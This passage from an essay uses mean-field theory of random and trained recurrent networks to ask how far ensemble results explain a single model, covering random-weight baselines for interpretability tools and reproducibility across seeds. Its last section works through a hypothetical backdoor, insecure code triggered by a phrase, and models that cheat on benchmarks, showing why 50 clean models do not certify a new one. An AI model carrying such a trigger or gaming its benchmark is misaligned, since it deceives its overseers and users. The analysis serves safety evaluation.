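As in Sober's classroom example, if an experimenter draws a hundred networks and deletes those that are not chaotic, the deletion explains why all the remaining networks are chaotic, but not why A is. Coupling strength can explain why A is chaotic because it acts on each network. J₀ also provides the rule that Helgeson asks for, since A has the same pattern of connections at g = 0.6 as at g = 1.5. The explanation of A's chaos therefore passes even the test that Birch considers too strict.

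Birch's worry still applies to narrower changes. If 50 of A's units were chaotic by themselves, and so were the other 950, weakening the connections within either group would leave the network chaotic, and the strict test would wrongly rule out both groups.

The random networks thus support Sober's view of selection, but they also show that a quantity describing a population can explain a member if it acts on that member. They do not support Neander's view, because nothing accumulates when a program draws weights independently. Changes do accumulate in training, where each step starts from the weights left by the previous one.

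## Training changes which networks are typical

A result that holds for almost every random draw of the weights may fail for network C after training, even if none of its individual weights looks unusual. Training can change each weight by much less than the spread of the initial weights, but the changes are coordinated across the network, so their effects add up.

### A pattern hidden among random weights

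Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied the simplest version of this, in which each weight is the sum of a random part and a structured part:

J_ij = gχ_ij + m_i n_j / N

The χ_ij are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/N, so the first term alone is the 1988 model. The second term has rank one, so two lists of N numbers, m and n, determine all of its N² entries. It uses n to combine the units' outputs into a single number and feeds that number back to the units in proportions set by m.

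If N = 1,000, g = 1.5, and m and n are the same list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution with variance 2, a typical random weight is about 0.047 in size and a typical structured weight is about 0.002. Adding the structure raises the root-mean-square weight by less than 0.1 per cent, which is about as much as it varies between draws, so a histogram of the weights would not reveal the structure.

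The input that unit i receives through the structured part is m_i κ, where

κ = (1/N) Σ_j n_j φ(x_j)

This overlap κ is the new order parameter. If the activity is unrelated to n, the terms of the sum cancel and κ is close to zero. If units with a positive n_j tend to have positive outputs, the terms add up, and a thousand tiny weights together produce an input as large as the one from the random weights. That input keeps the activity aligned with n.

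For lists with mean zero, a state in which every unit is constant has to satisfy

κ = s κ ⟨φ′⟩ and Δ = g²⟨φ²⟩ + σ_m² κ²

Here s = (1/N) Σ_j m_j n_j is the strength of the structure, σ_m² is the variance of the entries of m, and Δ is the variance of the states across units. The first equation requires either κ = 0 or ⟨φ′⟩ = 1/s. The condition for the onset of chaos is the familiar one, g²⟨φ′²⟩ = 1, and s affects it only by changing how many units sit on the flat parts of tanh. Solving these equations at g = 1.5 gives, for a large network:

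| Strength s | Overlap κ | Activity of each unit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.52 | Zero | Chaotic, around zero |
| 1.52 to 1.71 | Not zero | Chaotic, around a value of its own |
| Above 1.71 | Not zero | Constant |

The network in the example above has s = 2, so its activity is constant, although the random part alone would make it chaotic. The biased networks of Martorell and colleagues are the special case in which all entries of m are equal and all entries of n are equal. In the example, the positive and negative entries balance, so the average of all the weights would not reveal the non-random part.

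The eigenvalues do show the structure. Those of the random part fill a disc of radius 1.5, and the structured part adds a single eigenvalue near 2. A purely random matrix of this size has a real eigenvalue that large with probability roughly 10^(−44), so this network is an extreme exception in the original ensemble. Shuffling its weights among the connections would keep the histogram the same but destroy the pattern, and the chaos would very probably return. The same shuffle leaves A chaotic, so shuffling distinguishes a network with coordinated weights from one without.

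Unlike the theory of A and B, this theory makes different predictions for different units. It predicts that the mean input to unit 17, averaged over draws of the random part, is κm_17. In the example, m accounts for about 37 per cent of the variance of the constant states, and the rest depends on the random weights. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic also tested the theory's predictions about the whole population. In a simulated network of 3,500 units that received an external input, the two leading directions of activity lay in the plane defined by m and the pattern of inputs.

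### Structure that training finds for itself

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic chose m and n independently of the random weights. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes every weight in whatever direction reduces the error. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020) found that a low-rank matrix described these changes well in networks trained on several neuroscience tasks, even though gradient descent doesn't require the changes to have low rank. But the trained networks also relied on correlations between the changes and the initial weights, so adding C's changes to A's weights might not produce a second network that performs C's task. For the same reason, a theory that treats the changes and the initial weights as independent leaves out some of what makes C work.

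The mean-field calculation can include such correlations if it models the process that produced them. *Local Dynamics in Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), an early example, derived a theory for networks that learn to hold several fixed points. Training in these networks changes only the readout weights, which turn the units' activity into an output.

In the Hopfield model of memory, a simple formula takes the place of training. Each stored pattern ξ^μ is a list of N random numbers, and the weights are

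J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ

The stored patterns determine every weight, so the ensemble is a distribution over possible sets of memories. In *Transient dynamics of associative memory models*, Clark (2026) derived the mean-field equations for this ensemble, which contain the autocorrelation, the average response to a small push and the overlap between the activity and the pattern being recalled. In a network of N two-state units, stable recall disappears at about 0.14N patterns, or 140 patterns for 1,000 units. Clark found that above this limit, activity can still pass close to a stored pattern before drifting away, which a theory of fixed points alone would not describe.

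### Reweighting the ensemble by performance

For networks trained by gradient descent, a theory can start from the weights that a long and slightly noisy training run leaves behind. Suppose that each step reduces the error, pulls the weights a little towards zero and adds a small random change. After enough steps, the probability of finding a particular set of weights settles at

P(weights | data) ∝ P₀(weights) × exp(−error/T)

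P₀ is a Gaussian distribution like the one that produced A and B, and the amount of noise sets T. In Bayesian terms, P₀ is the prior and the resulting distribution is the posterior. The new ensemble contains the same networks as the old one, but networks that perform the task badly lose nearly all of their probability.

Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, averaged over weights with this distribution. Their order parameters, called kernels, are products of a unit's activity at two times and in response to two inputs, averaged over units. The function c(τ) is a similar average for one network in a steady state. They compared recurrent networks, which use the same weights at every time step, with deep networks, which pass a signal once through a series of layers, each with its own weights.

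In one task, the network receives an input at the first step and only its final output counts. The theory has a control parameter λ, the square of the required output relative to the scale of the weights under the prior. When λ is small, the activity patterns at different steps are uncorrelated, and the two kinds of network have the same kernels. Above a critical value of λ, the recurrent network's patterns become correlated across steps. The correlation grows as the square root of the distance above that value, and an eigenvalue leaves the random disc.

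Bauer and colleagues obtained the square-root law exactly for linear networks with four time steps. The kernels of trained networks with 2,048 units closely followed the predicted curve. They also trained nonlinear networks to produce a ten-step cosine, and larger networks agreed better with the theory. But most of their analysis concerns linear networks, which cannot be chaotic, so it does not show how training ended the chaos in C.

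Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*, solved a closely related theory for tanh networks. Their network produces its output through

y(t) = (1/(Nγ)) Σ_i V_i φ(x_i(t))

where the V_i are readout weights and γ is a number chosen before training. If the activity is unrelated to the readout weights, the sum grows only as √N, so the output has a size of about 1/(γ√N). With 2,500 units and γ = 1, that is about 0.02. To produce an output of order 1, training has to rearrange the recurrent weights until the activity lines up with the readout. When γ is close to zero, even a weak alignment is enough, and the recurrent weights stay random.

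The order parameter is the correlation K(t,t′) = (1/N) Σ_i φ(x_i(t)) φ(x_i(t′)). In the limit of little noise, the trained network's K minimizes

S(K) = S_random(K) + (γ²/2) tr(K⁻¹K_y)

The first term alone gives the 1988 theory. K_y contains the corresponding products of the target output, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If K and K_y can be split into the same temporal patterns, such as sine waves, the second term is the target's power in each pattern divided by the activity's power in that pattern, summed over all patterns. This penalty is large when the task requires a pattern that the activity barely contains, and γ sets the penalty's weight.

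The theory therefore predicts that raising γ can turn a chaotic network into an orderly one. To test this, Clark and colleagues trained networks of 2,500 units to produce one period of a two-dimensional sine wave, lasting 10 units of time. They trained ten networks for each of several combinations of g and γ, then let them run until time 50. All the networks learned the period well, but those with small γ then became chaotic, while those with large γ kept oscillating. The predicted boundary between the two outcomes matched the simulations, and a larger g required a larger γ to suppress chaos.

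Each weight in these networks differs from a random one by an amount of order 1/N, as in Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic's model, but here training produces the structure. As γ rises, a pair of eigenvalues leaves the disc, and this pair corresponds to the oscillation. The input to a representative unit is no longer Gaussian, because the reweighting gives more weight to units whose activity helps with the task.

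A more realistic test used recordings from a macaque that made 27 kinds of reaching movement. Clark and colleagues trained networks of 1,024 units to reproduce the activity of eight muscles, with five runs for each setting. Networks with very different values of γ all did this accurately. Removing an eigenvalue outside the disc, especially one with a large imaginary part, made the output much worse, while removing one inside the disc had almost no effect. This is evidence about the trained networks, and anyone could run the same test on C. Clark and colleagues could not yet solve the mean-field equations for this task, so the result supports the general picture but not the theory's numerical predictions.

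In this ensemble, all large networks trained on the same task with the same g and γ have the same population averages, but their individual weights and single-unit responses differ. The theory also predicts that if noisy training continues after a network has learned the task, unit 17's response will slowly change while the output and K stay stable.

### Following one network's learning curve

The posterior describes only the end of training. In *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Vaidya applies the mean-field equations to the training process. The network's output returns to the units through random feedback weights. Learning slowly changes only the readout weights, each in proportion to the current error and the activity of its unit. The recurrent weights stay fixed, but the feedback loop adds a rank-one term to the connections, because the readout combines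 the activity of all the units into one number and the feedback weights send that number back to them.

The order parameters are the output, divided by √N and written ŷ, and the autocorrelation as a function of two separate times, since a learning network is not in a steady state. Learning is much slower than the activity, so over short delays the equation for c(τ) gains only one term:

d²c/dτ² = c − g²⟨φ(x(t)) φ(x(t+τ))⟩ − ŷ²

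In the picture of the rolling ball, ŷ² is a constant push away from zero, so the ball comes to rest at a positive value and part of each unit's activity persists. As learning increases ŷ, the dip in the landscape becomes narrower and shallower, and it disappears when g²⟨φ′²⟩ falls to 1. At g = 1.3 this happens at ŷ = 0.2, one fifth of the way to the target of 1. The rapid fluctuations then stop, and the output rises smoothly.

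Vaidya compared this prediction with 33 simulated runs of 5,000 units. The fluctuations did disappear at about ŷ = 0.2. But the delay before the output began to rise differed between runs, whereas the theory gives a single curve. The runs agreed closely with the theory only after Vaidya shifted each one in time so that all reached 0.8 together. The comparison therefore tests the shape of the learning curve and the output at which chaos ends, but not when learning starts in a given network.

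### Typical solutions and the ones training finds

The posterior exactly describes the results of the noisy training procedure that defines it, once that procedure has run long enough. Ordinary training stops when the error is low, and its noise comes from computing each step on a small sample of the data. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, point out that this noise depends on the current weights and differs between directions, so the trained weights need not follow a distribution of the posterior's form. They also describe the effects of finite size and finite data as the main frontier for such theories.

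The typical network that solves a task may therefore differ from the typical network that training produces. Scardecchia (2025), in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, found a large gap of this kind in a simpler problem, the search for fixed points of random networks whose two-state units also act on themselves. When this self-coupling is strong enough, dense clusters of fixed points appear, and some search algorithms reach them even though they contain only a tiny minority of all the fixed points. A theory of the typical fixed point would not describe the ones these algorithms find. Scardecchia's result concerns network states, not trained weights, but statistical physicists have found similar rare, dense regions among the solutions of other learning problems.

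*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows more directly that training favors some solutions over others. Its method trains a network, then trains another with a penalty if the first one's activity predicts the second one's too well, and repeats the process. On standard neuroscience tasks, ordinary training tends to produce networks that store information in fixed points or in regions where the activity moves very slowly. The alternative networks stored the same information in activity that kept changing, and some performed better in difficult conditions that were not part of their training.

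So at least two ensembles are defensible for C. One consists of all networks that solve its task, weighted by the prior. The other consists of the networks that its training program would produce from different random seeds. This second ensemble has the same advantage as the ensemble for A, because a program defines its probabilities exactly. It has no convenient formula, but one can sample it by running the program many times.

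### What thousands of trained networks share

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained thousands of networks with several architectures on three tasks: storing three bits, producing sine waves, and adding up one of two signals depending on the context. The shapes of the activity patterns differed considerably between architectures, but the arrangement of the fixed points and the paths between them was often the same. Networks that stored three bits, for example, had a stable fixed point for each of the eight possible memories, but the distances and angles between these points varied.

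*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reported that a single trained network does not always show how the others work. On some tasks, networks with identical settings found qualitatively different solutions, though reducing each network to a simple description of its dynamics left only a handful of classes. Activity recorded during the trained task partly predicted a network's class, even though all the networks gave the same outputs on that task.

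The most systematic study is *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), by Huang, Singh, Martinelli and Rajan. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks: storing bits, producing a sine wave, comparing two signals separated by a delay, and tracking position from information about movement. They then measured how much the networks differed in their behavior under conditions outside the training data, in their dynamics, and in their weights.

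| Change | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Falls | Rises | Mixed |
| Training that restructures the network more | Falls | Rises | Mixed |
| Larger network | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Penalties that favour simpler connections | Falls | Falls | Falls |

The first two rows show that whether networks are "more alike" depends on whether we compare their dynamics or their weights. Fewer dynamics suit a demanding task, but the networks that produce them can have less similar weights. Two networks could therefore share an explanation of their dynamics but need different explanations of their individual connections.

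The effect of size on the dynamics fits the mean-field theories, in which population averages do not vary between large networks. Clark and colleagues argue that training small networks from different seeds, a common practice, produces variety partly because the networks are small. They vary γ instead, because the differences it produces persist however large the networks are.

Researchers have to check case by case which features recur across training runs. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes networks that learned to switch between three rhythms. The networks developed several different internal structures, even though they had the same task and training objective. In most runs, the units that generated the slowest rhythm remained relatively independent of the other units, so this feature is a better candidate for a general explanation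 than one found in a single run.

### How far to narrow the ensemble

These results suggest a series of ensembles for C, each more specific than the one before:

| Ensemble | What still varies between its members |
|---|---|
| Gaussian weights with g = 1.5 | Every weight |
| Networks that solve C's task, for a given g and γ | All weights, within the limits the task sets |
| Networks that C's training program produces | The random seed |
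| Networks that the program produces from C's seed | Nothing |

Suppose that C is not chaotic. Such networks are very rare in the first ensemble, but may make up nearly all of the others. In the last ensemble the result is certain, because C is the only member. Applying the theory there means repeating C's training and then simulating C, which doesn't show which of C's features made it non-chaotic. Making the behaviour more probable is therefore not enough to make an explanation better.

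Philosophers of probability call a similar choice the reference class problem. A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to several groups with different death rates, and it isn't obvious which rate applies. Wesley Salmon proposed choosing the broadest group that no further relevant factor divides, where a factor is relevant if it changes the probability of the outcome. In his account, adding an irrelevant factor makes an explanation worse.

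The rule gives different answers for different properties of C. In the theory of Clark and colleagues, the task, g and γ determine whether a large network is chaotic, and the seed makes almost no difference. Because of this self-averaging, an explanation of why C is not chaotic can stop at the second ensemble. The response of unit 17 varies between seeds, so it can be determined only from C's own weights.

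When a property depends on the seed, naming the seed explains little. Seed 4,127 determines C's initial weights, but seed 4,128 gives unrelated ones, so we can't tell from the number what mattered. A useful explanation would replace the seed with a measurable feature of the initial weights or starting state. In Vaidya's runs, for example, something about each run fixed when its output began to rise. A quantity that predicted this delay, even imperfectly, would explain more than the list of 33 seeds.

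An explanation can also become circular if one narrows the ensemble using the behaviour to be explained. In the reaching task, networks with g above 1 mostly matched the population activity of the monkey's motor cortex best when γ was around 0.1, but a value chosen for that match can't then explain it. Clark and colleagues also compared how strongly single units responded to the different reaches, and intermediate values of γ again did best. This second comparison is better support for those values, although both measures come from the same recordings.

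A wider ensemble sometimes explains more. If every network that the usual program produces stores its memories in fixed points, we cannot tell from those networks alone whether the task requires fixed points or the training method tends to produce them. Networks trained to avoid earlier solutions performed some tasks without fixed points, so those tasks do not require them. If C was trained on one of these tasks and has fixed points, the explanation has to include how C was trained as well as what it was trained to do.

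## What ensemble theory offers someone interpreting a single trained model

Someone who wants to understand network C can study the program that trained it or examine its 999,000 weights. Researchers disagree about which gives more understanding, and most of them have larger networks in mind, such as language models. A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text and can have billions of weights.

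### The recipe and the finished weights

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, conclude that, at least for now, we understand a network best through its architecture, its objective (the quantity that training tries to improve) and its learning rule. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and students can learn what each line does. Training then produces millions of weights. Anyone can inspect them all, but Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they grasped how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

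Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a network with broad abilities can be described compactly. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a short list of rules for Go, and any list leaves out rules that matter a great deal. They expect networks with broad abilities to be like Go, because such networks mostly store unrelated facts about the world, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. No principle generates these facts, so no short description of the weights could contain them. Lillicrap and Kording do not claim to have proved this, and they allow that someone may yet find a compact account.

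They also reject the comparison with a gas. They argue that temperature and pressure describe a gas well because its atoms are all alike, can trade places and have short memories, whereas a brain cell may be unique and have a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. Trained units differ from atoms in the same way.

The objection holds for individual units but does not rule out a theory of averages, since theories of trained ensembles predict population averages for networks whose units differ. Such a theory cannot explain what each unit contributes, which Lillicrap and Kording also say is missing. They recommend studying the architecture, objective and learning rule, which together with the data define an ensemble.

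Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about theory in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They expect a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of training that predicts aggregate statistics of a network's weights, internal activity and performance. They compare it to physics, and compare mechanistic interpretability, the study of features and circuits inside a trained model, to biology. They think the theory could be used to test assumptions that interpretability researchers usually take for granted, such as that a concept corresponds to a direction in activity space, or that a circuit occupies only a few of a model's components. But they also think it will be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own. For example, nobody can write an equation that separates dogs from cats by their pixels, which they say is why people invented deep learning.

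One reason to study an individual model is that it is easy to examine. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that researchers can read every activation and intervene anywhere, advantages that other sciences lack. The paper treats explanations as simplified models that answer chosen questions. This is more modest than the realist view it also describes, in which a network implements one particular algorithm and the researcher's job is to find it.

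Its worked example shows why interventions matter. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, P and Q, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. If a researcher switches off Q, the output stays correct, which suggests that P produces it. Switching off P instead suggests that Q does. Both accounts pass the usual test and are equally simple. Setting P to 1 while the input is 0, and then doing the same with Q, shows that either node alone can make the output 1. A survey of similar networks would not have settled the question, which is about how this one is connected.

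### What random weights already produce

An ensemble can still help a researcher interpret C, first by providing a baseline. If a method gives the same result for C and for networks with random weights, that result is not evidence of anything C learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison for sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool. At each token, a layer of a language model produces an activation vector x, which is a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to write x as a sum of a few directions taken from a large dictionary:

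x ≈ Σ_j z_j d_j

The directions d_j are the same for every text, and nearly all the coefficients z_j are zero at any one token. Each entry j is called a latent, and researchers hope it stands for a single concept. They usually score latents automatically. One language model reads passages in which the latent is active and describes what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages are the ones that activate the latent.

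Heap and colleagues used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained separate autoencoders on several versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- a version with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept (the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output);
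- the model as it was before training began;
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector each time a token occurred.

The second version resembles network C after a shuffle, because it preserves the typical size of the weights but destroys their arrangement. Heap and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 100 million tokens and scored 100 of its latents. In the largest model, scores for the randomized and trained versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the randomized and trained versions was wider in small models.

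A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z has few nonzero entries. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, its output is

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same sparse z describes the output. Text is sparse in this sense because each position holds one token out of tens of thousands. A random network gives each token a new direction and uses that direction whenever the token returns. An autoencoder can therefore find a latent for the word "river", and a language model can describe that latent correctly. In the control, tokens have no consistent direction for the autoencoder to find. Real layers are nonlinear, however, and Heap and colleagues present this explanation as only one possibility. In their toy experiments, random nonlinear networks sometimes made the activity look even sparser than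 the input.

Training had an effect that the scores did not capture. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the randomized models, most still responded to only one token or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders have found something learned, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

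Mean-field theory can sometimes predict such a baseline without a simulation. As Huang and Deng describe, a random layered network becomes a Gaussian process when its layers are very wide. The similarity between its responses to two inputs can then be calculated layer by layer, using the same kind of Gaussian average that appears in the equation for c(τ), with two inputs in place of two times. Training isn't needed to explain similarities that persist through the layers of such a random network. For an actual language model, it is easier to randomize the weights a few times and rerun the method.

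### Testing a finding against the baseline

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis without the proper correction found regions that seemed to respond.) The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomized ones, and computes

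p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With B = 100, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple linear models that try to read a fact off a network's activations:

| What the probe predicts | Model | Result against 100 randomized versions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | No layer is distinguishable from random |
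| Each word's part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers do better |
| The latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia, 160 million parameters | The final layers do better |

For the film reviews, every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, so a researcher who compared it only with guessing would have reported a positive result. The negative result does not show that BERT ignores sentiment, because a random network passes on much of the information in the words, and words such as "awful" already reveal a review's sentiment. The trained model's advantage over the random network also grew in later layers and might have passed the test with more data.

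The conclusions one can draw from the comparison depend on which weights one randomizes. In the geography test, the randomized versions kept their trained embeddings. A probe applied directly to those embeddings explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates, and a probe applied after the random layers explained about 38 per cent. The probe did slightly better after the trained layers than after the random ones. The layers therefore add little geographical information to the embeddings, but it doesn't follow that the model learned little geography, because training produced the embeddings too.

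In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. On activations from a Gemma 2 model with about 2 billion parameters, autoencoders with partly random components scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The scores were also close for isolating concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

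The best of these baselines was only partly random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values, but each could still have a component of 0.6 along any other direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, one type of autoencoder explained 58 per cent of the variance in the activations instead of 85 per cent, and editing scores fell too. But those autoencoders were still about as good at isolating concepts, perhaps because some of their 73,728 random directions are bound to match a given concept by chance.

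Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. The researchers present all this as a criticism of how autoencoders are evaluated, not as a verdict on the autoencoders themselves.

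Other methods do separate trained models from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's individual dimensions, without training an autoencoder. On two randomized models, none of 175 candidate features reached the paper's threshold. On a third, 11 did, and a further search without labels found one feature, which responded to an incoherent mixture of tokens. The random models still scored above chance, which the paper attributes to similarities between the embeddings that persist through random layers.

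*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) responds to Heap and colleagues with a baseline inside the trained model. It groups features that appear to represent a concept, such as a US state in a question about its capital, and intervenes on them to change the answer. It also intervenes on a random set of features of the same size, spread over the layers in the same way. The difference between the two effects measures what the concept label adds. A comparison with a randomized model could not measure this, because a randomized model has no correct answers to change.

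### Regularities that need no special story

Some of C's properties do come from training but are so common among trained networks that C's own history is unlikely to explain them. For example, Huang and Deng describe how a trained network's error rises steeply when its weights move in a few directions but barely rises in most others. Someone who finds that C tolerates most small changes to its weights therefore needn't suppose that C developed a special form of redundancy.

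Simon and colleagues give an example in which theory also shows what would change the outcome, as the dependency account of explanation requires. In language models with the usual scaling of weights and learning rates, the best learning rate (the size of each training step) falls as the layers get wider. With another scaling, derived from the theory of infinitely wide networks, it stays nearly constant. If a widened model trains badly at the learning rate that worked for a narrower one, the scaling is a more likely cause than any circuit inside the model.

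They also describe image generators with different architectures that produce nearly identical images from the same random noise. An explanation of one of these images that relied on a quirk of one architecture would be wrong, or at least unnecessary, because a generator without that quirk produces nearly the same image.

A common property can still have an uncommon cause in a particular network, as in the earlier example of chaos that came from 50 tightly connected units. The interpreter can leave the search for such a cause until last, but still needs to check for one.

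### What another training run would reproduce

A circuit found in one language model may not exist in a second model trained by the same program from another random seed. Training runs are expensive, so most studies of this question use small models.

*PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to the Pythia family, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of 50 runs including the five original models. The seed set both the initial weights and the order of the training data. Training proceeded very similarly across seeds at every size, though a few runs were outliers.

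Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The models began with nearly uniform predictions, quickly became more alike, then diverged sharply, and finally reconverged slowly. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. The models agreed more reliably on frequent tokens and function words, such as "the" and "of", than on rare tokens and content words. A finding about how a model handles articles is therefore more likely to recur in another seed than a finding about the names of rare diseases.

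Models can make similar predictions using different internal mechanisms. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens a model draws on at each position and are part of many published circuits. They trained 26 kinds of small model similar to GPT-2, with 50 seeds for each kind with two, four or eight layers and five seeds for each kind with twelve. For each head in one model, they found the head in the same layer of another model with the most similar attention patterns, and averaged this best similarity over all the other models.

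In one kind with eight layers, the average was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers generally recurred least, and the dip was deeper in models with more layers. Longer prompts also reduced the similarity. (A score of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70 per cent of a head recurs. Attention patterns contain no negative numbers, so unrelated heads also have a positive similarity, and picking the best of eight matches raises the score further. Untrained models would again provide a useful baseline.)

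Training the same models with a form of weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero, made the heads in deeper models considerably more alike but hardly changed how well the models predicted text. Whether a circuit recurs therefore depends partly on the training method and cannot be judged from the model's performance.

The heads that recur least across seeds can still be important. When Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time, the less reproducible heads tended to matter relatively more in later layers than in earlier ones, although the correlations were small and noisy. This is probably the best argument in these studies for examining the individual model, because an interpreter who kept only the findings that recur across seeds might leave out components the model depends on.

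Bali and colleagues found more agreement in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured it by computing how similar a model's responses are for every pair of inputs, then comparing these tables of similarities between models. The comparison with heads is only rough because the two were measured on different scales. Still, mean-field theory would lead one to expect this result, because such a table is an average over units, like the theory's order parameters, and so should hardly vary between seeds in a large network.

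The two studies suggest that scale increases some kinds of agreement between models and reduces others, since larger models agree more in their predictions but deeper ones agree less in their middle heads. Neither study includes a model close in size to the leading language models, so extrapolating either trend is risky. Simon and colleagues list the similarity of separately trained models as an open problem and cite recent evidence that apparent convergence depends heavily on how one measures it.

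The results of an interpretability tool can also vary between runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders from different seeds on the same layer of the same GPT-2 model. On average, a latent from one autoencoder had a close match in about 75 per cent of the others. Latents that almost always recurred accounted for most of the reconstruction of the activations. Those that almost never recurred mostly responded to punctuation, word fragments and other surface details.

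As a group, the unstable latents covered nearly the same region of the activation space each time, so they were not just noise. The autoencoders divided that region into different directions. A researcher who fails to find a latent again should therefore check whether the model has changed or only the autoencoder's dictionary.

### What population averages cannot locate

Ensemble theory can predict that two trained models will have the same table of similarities, but that table doesn't show which direction stands for which concept. Let X be a matrix with one row for each unit and one column for each input. The similarities between inputs, averaged over the N units, are

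K = XᵀX / N

Now rotate the whole pattern of activity by replacing X with RX, where R is any rotation matrix, so that RᵀR is the identity. Then

(RX)ᵀ(RX) / N = XᵀRᵀRX / N = K

Every direction in the activity has moved, but K is exactly the same. Suppose K shows that a model responds alike to all sentences about rivers and differently to sentences about banks. Some direction then separates the two groups, but K would be the same for any orientation of that direction among the units. Finding or removing the direction requires X itself.

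Even X does not settle what a direction represents. If sentences about rivers also contain more place names, the direction could represent either. Separating the two would require testing river sentences without place names, and changing the activity along the direction to see which outputs follow. Knowing that most models trained on the same text have some such direction gives a reason to run this experiment, and perhaps a guess at the answer.

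### From most models to this one

It is tempting to use an ensemble result as a safety check on a model nobody has examined closely. Suppose a company trains 50 language models with one program and 50 seeds. It tests each for a dangerous behaviour, such as writing insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, and finds the behaviour in none of them. It then trains another model, M, with the same program and reasons as follows:

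1. None of the 50 models has the behaviour, so almost no model from this program has it.
2. M comes from this program.
3. So M does not have it.

Fifty models are too few for the first step. If a share f of all models from the program had the behaviour, the chance of finding none in 50 would be (1 − f)⁵⁰. This is still 5 per cent when f is 0.058, so the results are compatible with the behaviour occurring in one model out of 17. To lower that limit to one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the company would need about 30,000 models without the behaviour. The test may also have missed the behaviour in some of the 50 if nobody tried the right phrase.

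The size of the models doesn't make up for the small number of runs. Mean-field theory shows that large deviations of population averages are exponentially rare in large networks, but a behaviour triggered by one phrase may hardly affect any population average. Those results also assume that the weights are independent, and training makes them dependent.

The second step fails if the company chose M for a reason. Suppose that 1 per cent of models have learned to cheat on the company's benchmark, that cheating always gives the highest score, and that the company trains 20 models and releases the one that scores best. The released model cheats if any of the 20 does, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. Selection has therefore made the released model about 18 times as likely to cheat as a model picked at random. Further training after the selection would also weaken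 the inference, because the 50 tested models did not go through it.

Now suppose that the share really is 1 per cent and that M is a random pick. The conclusion still doesn't follow, only that M probably lacks the behaviour. That is a reasonable estimate for someone who knows nothing else about M, but it should change as soon as someone examines M. Take an interpretability test that detects the behaviour in 90 per cent of the models that have it and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of those that don't. If the test raises an alarm on M, the probability that M has the behaviour is

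(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.48

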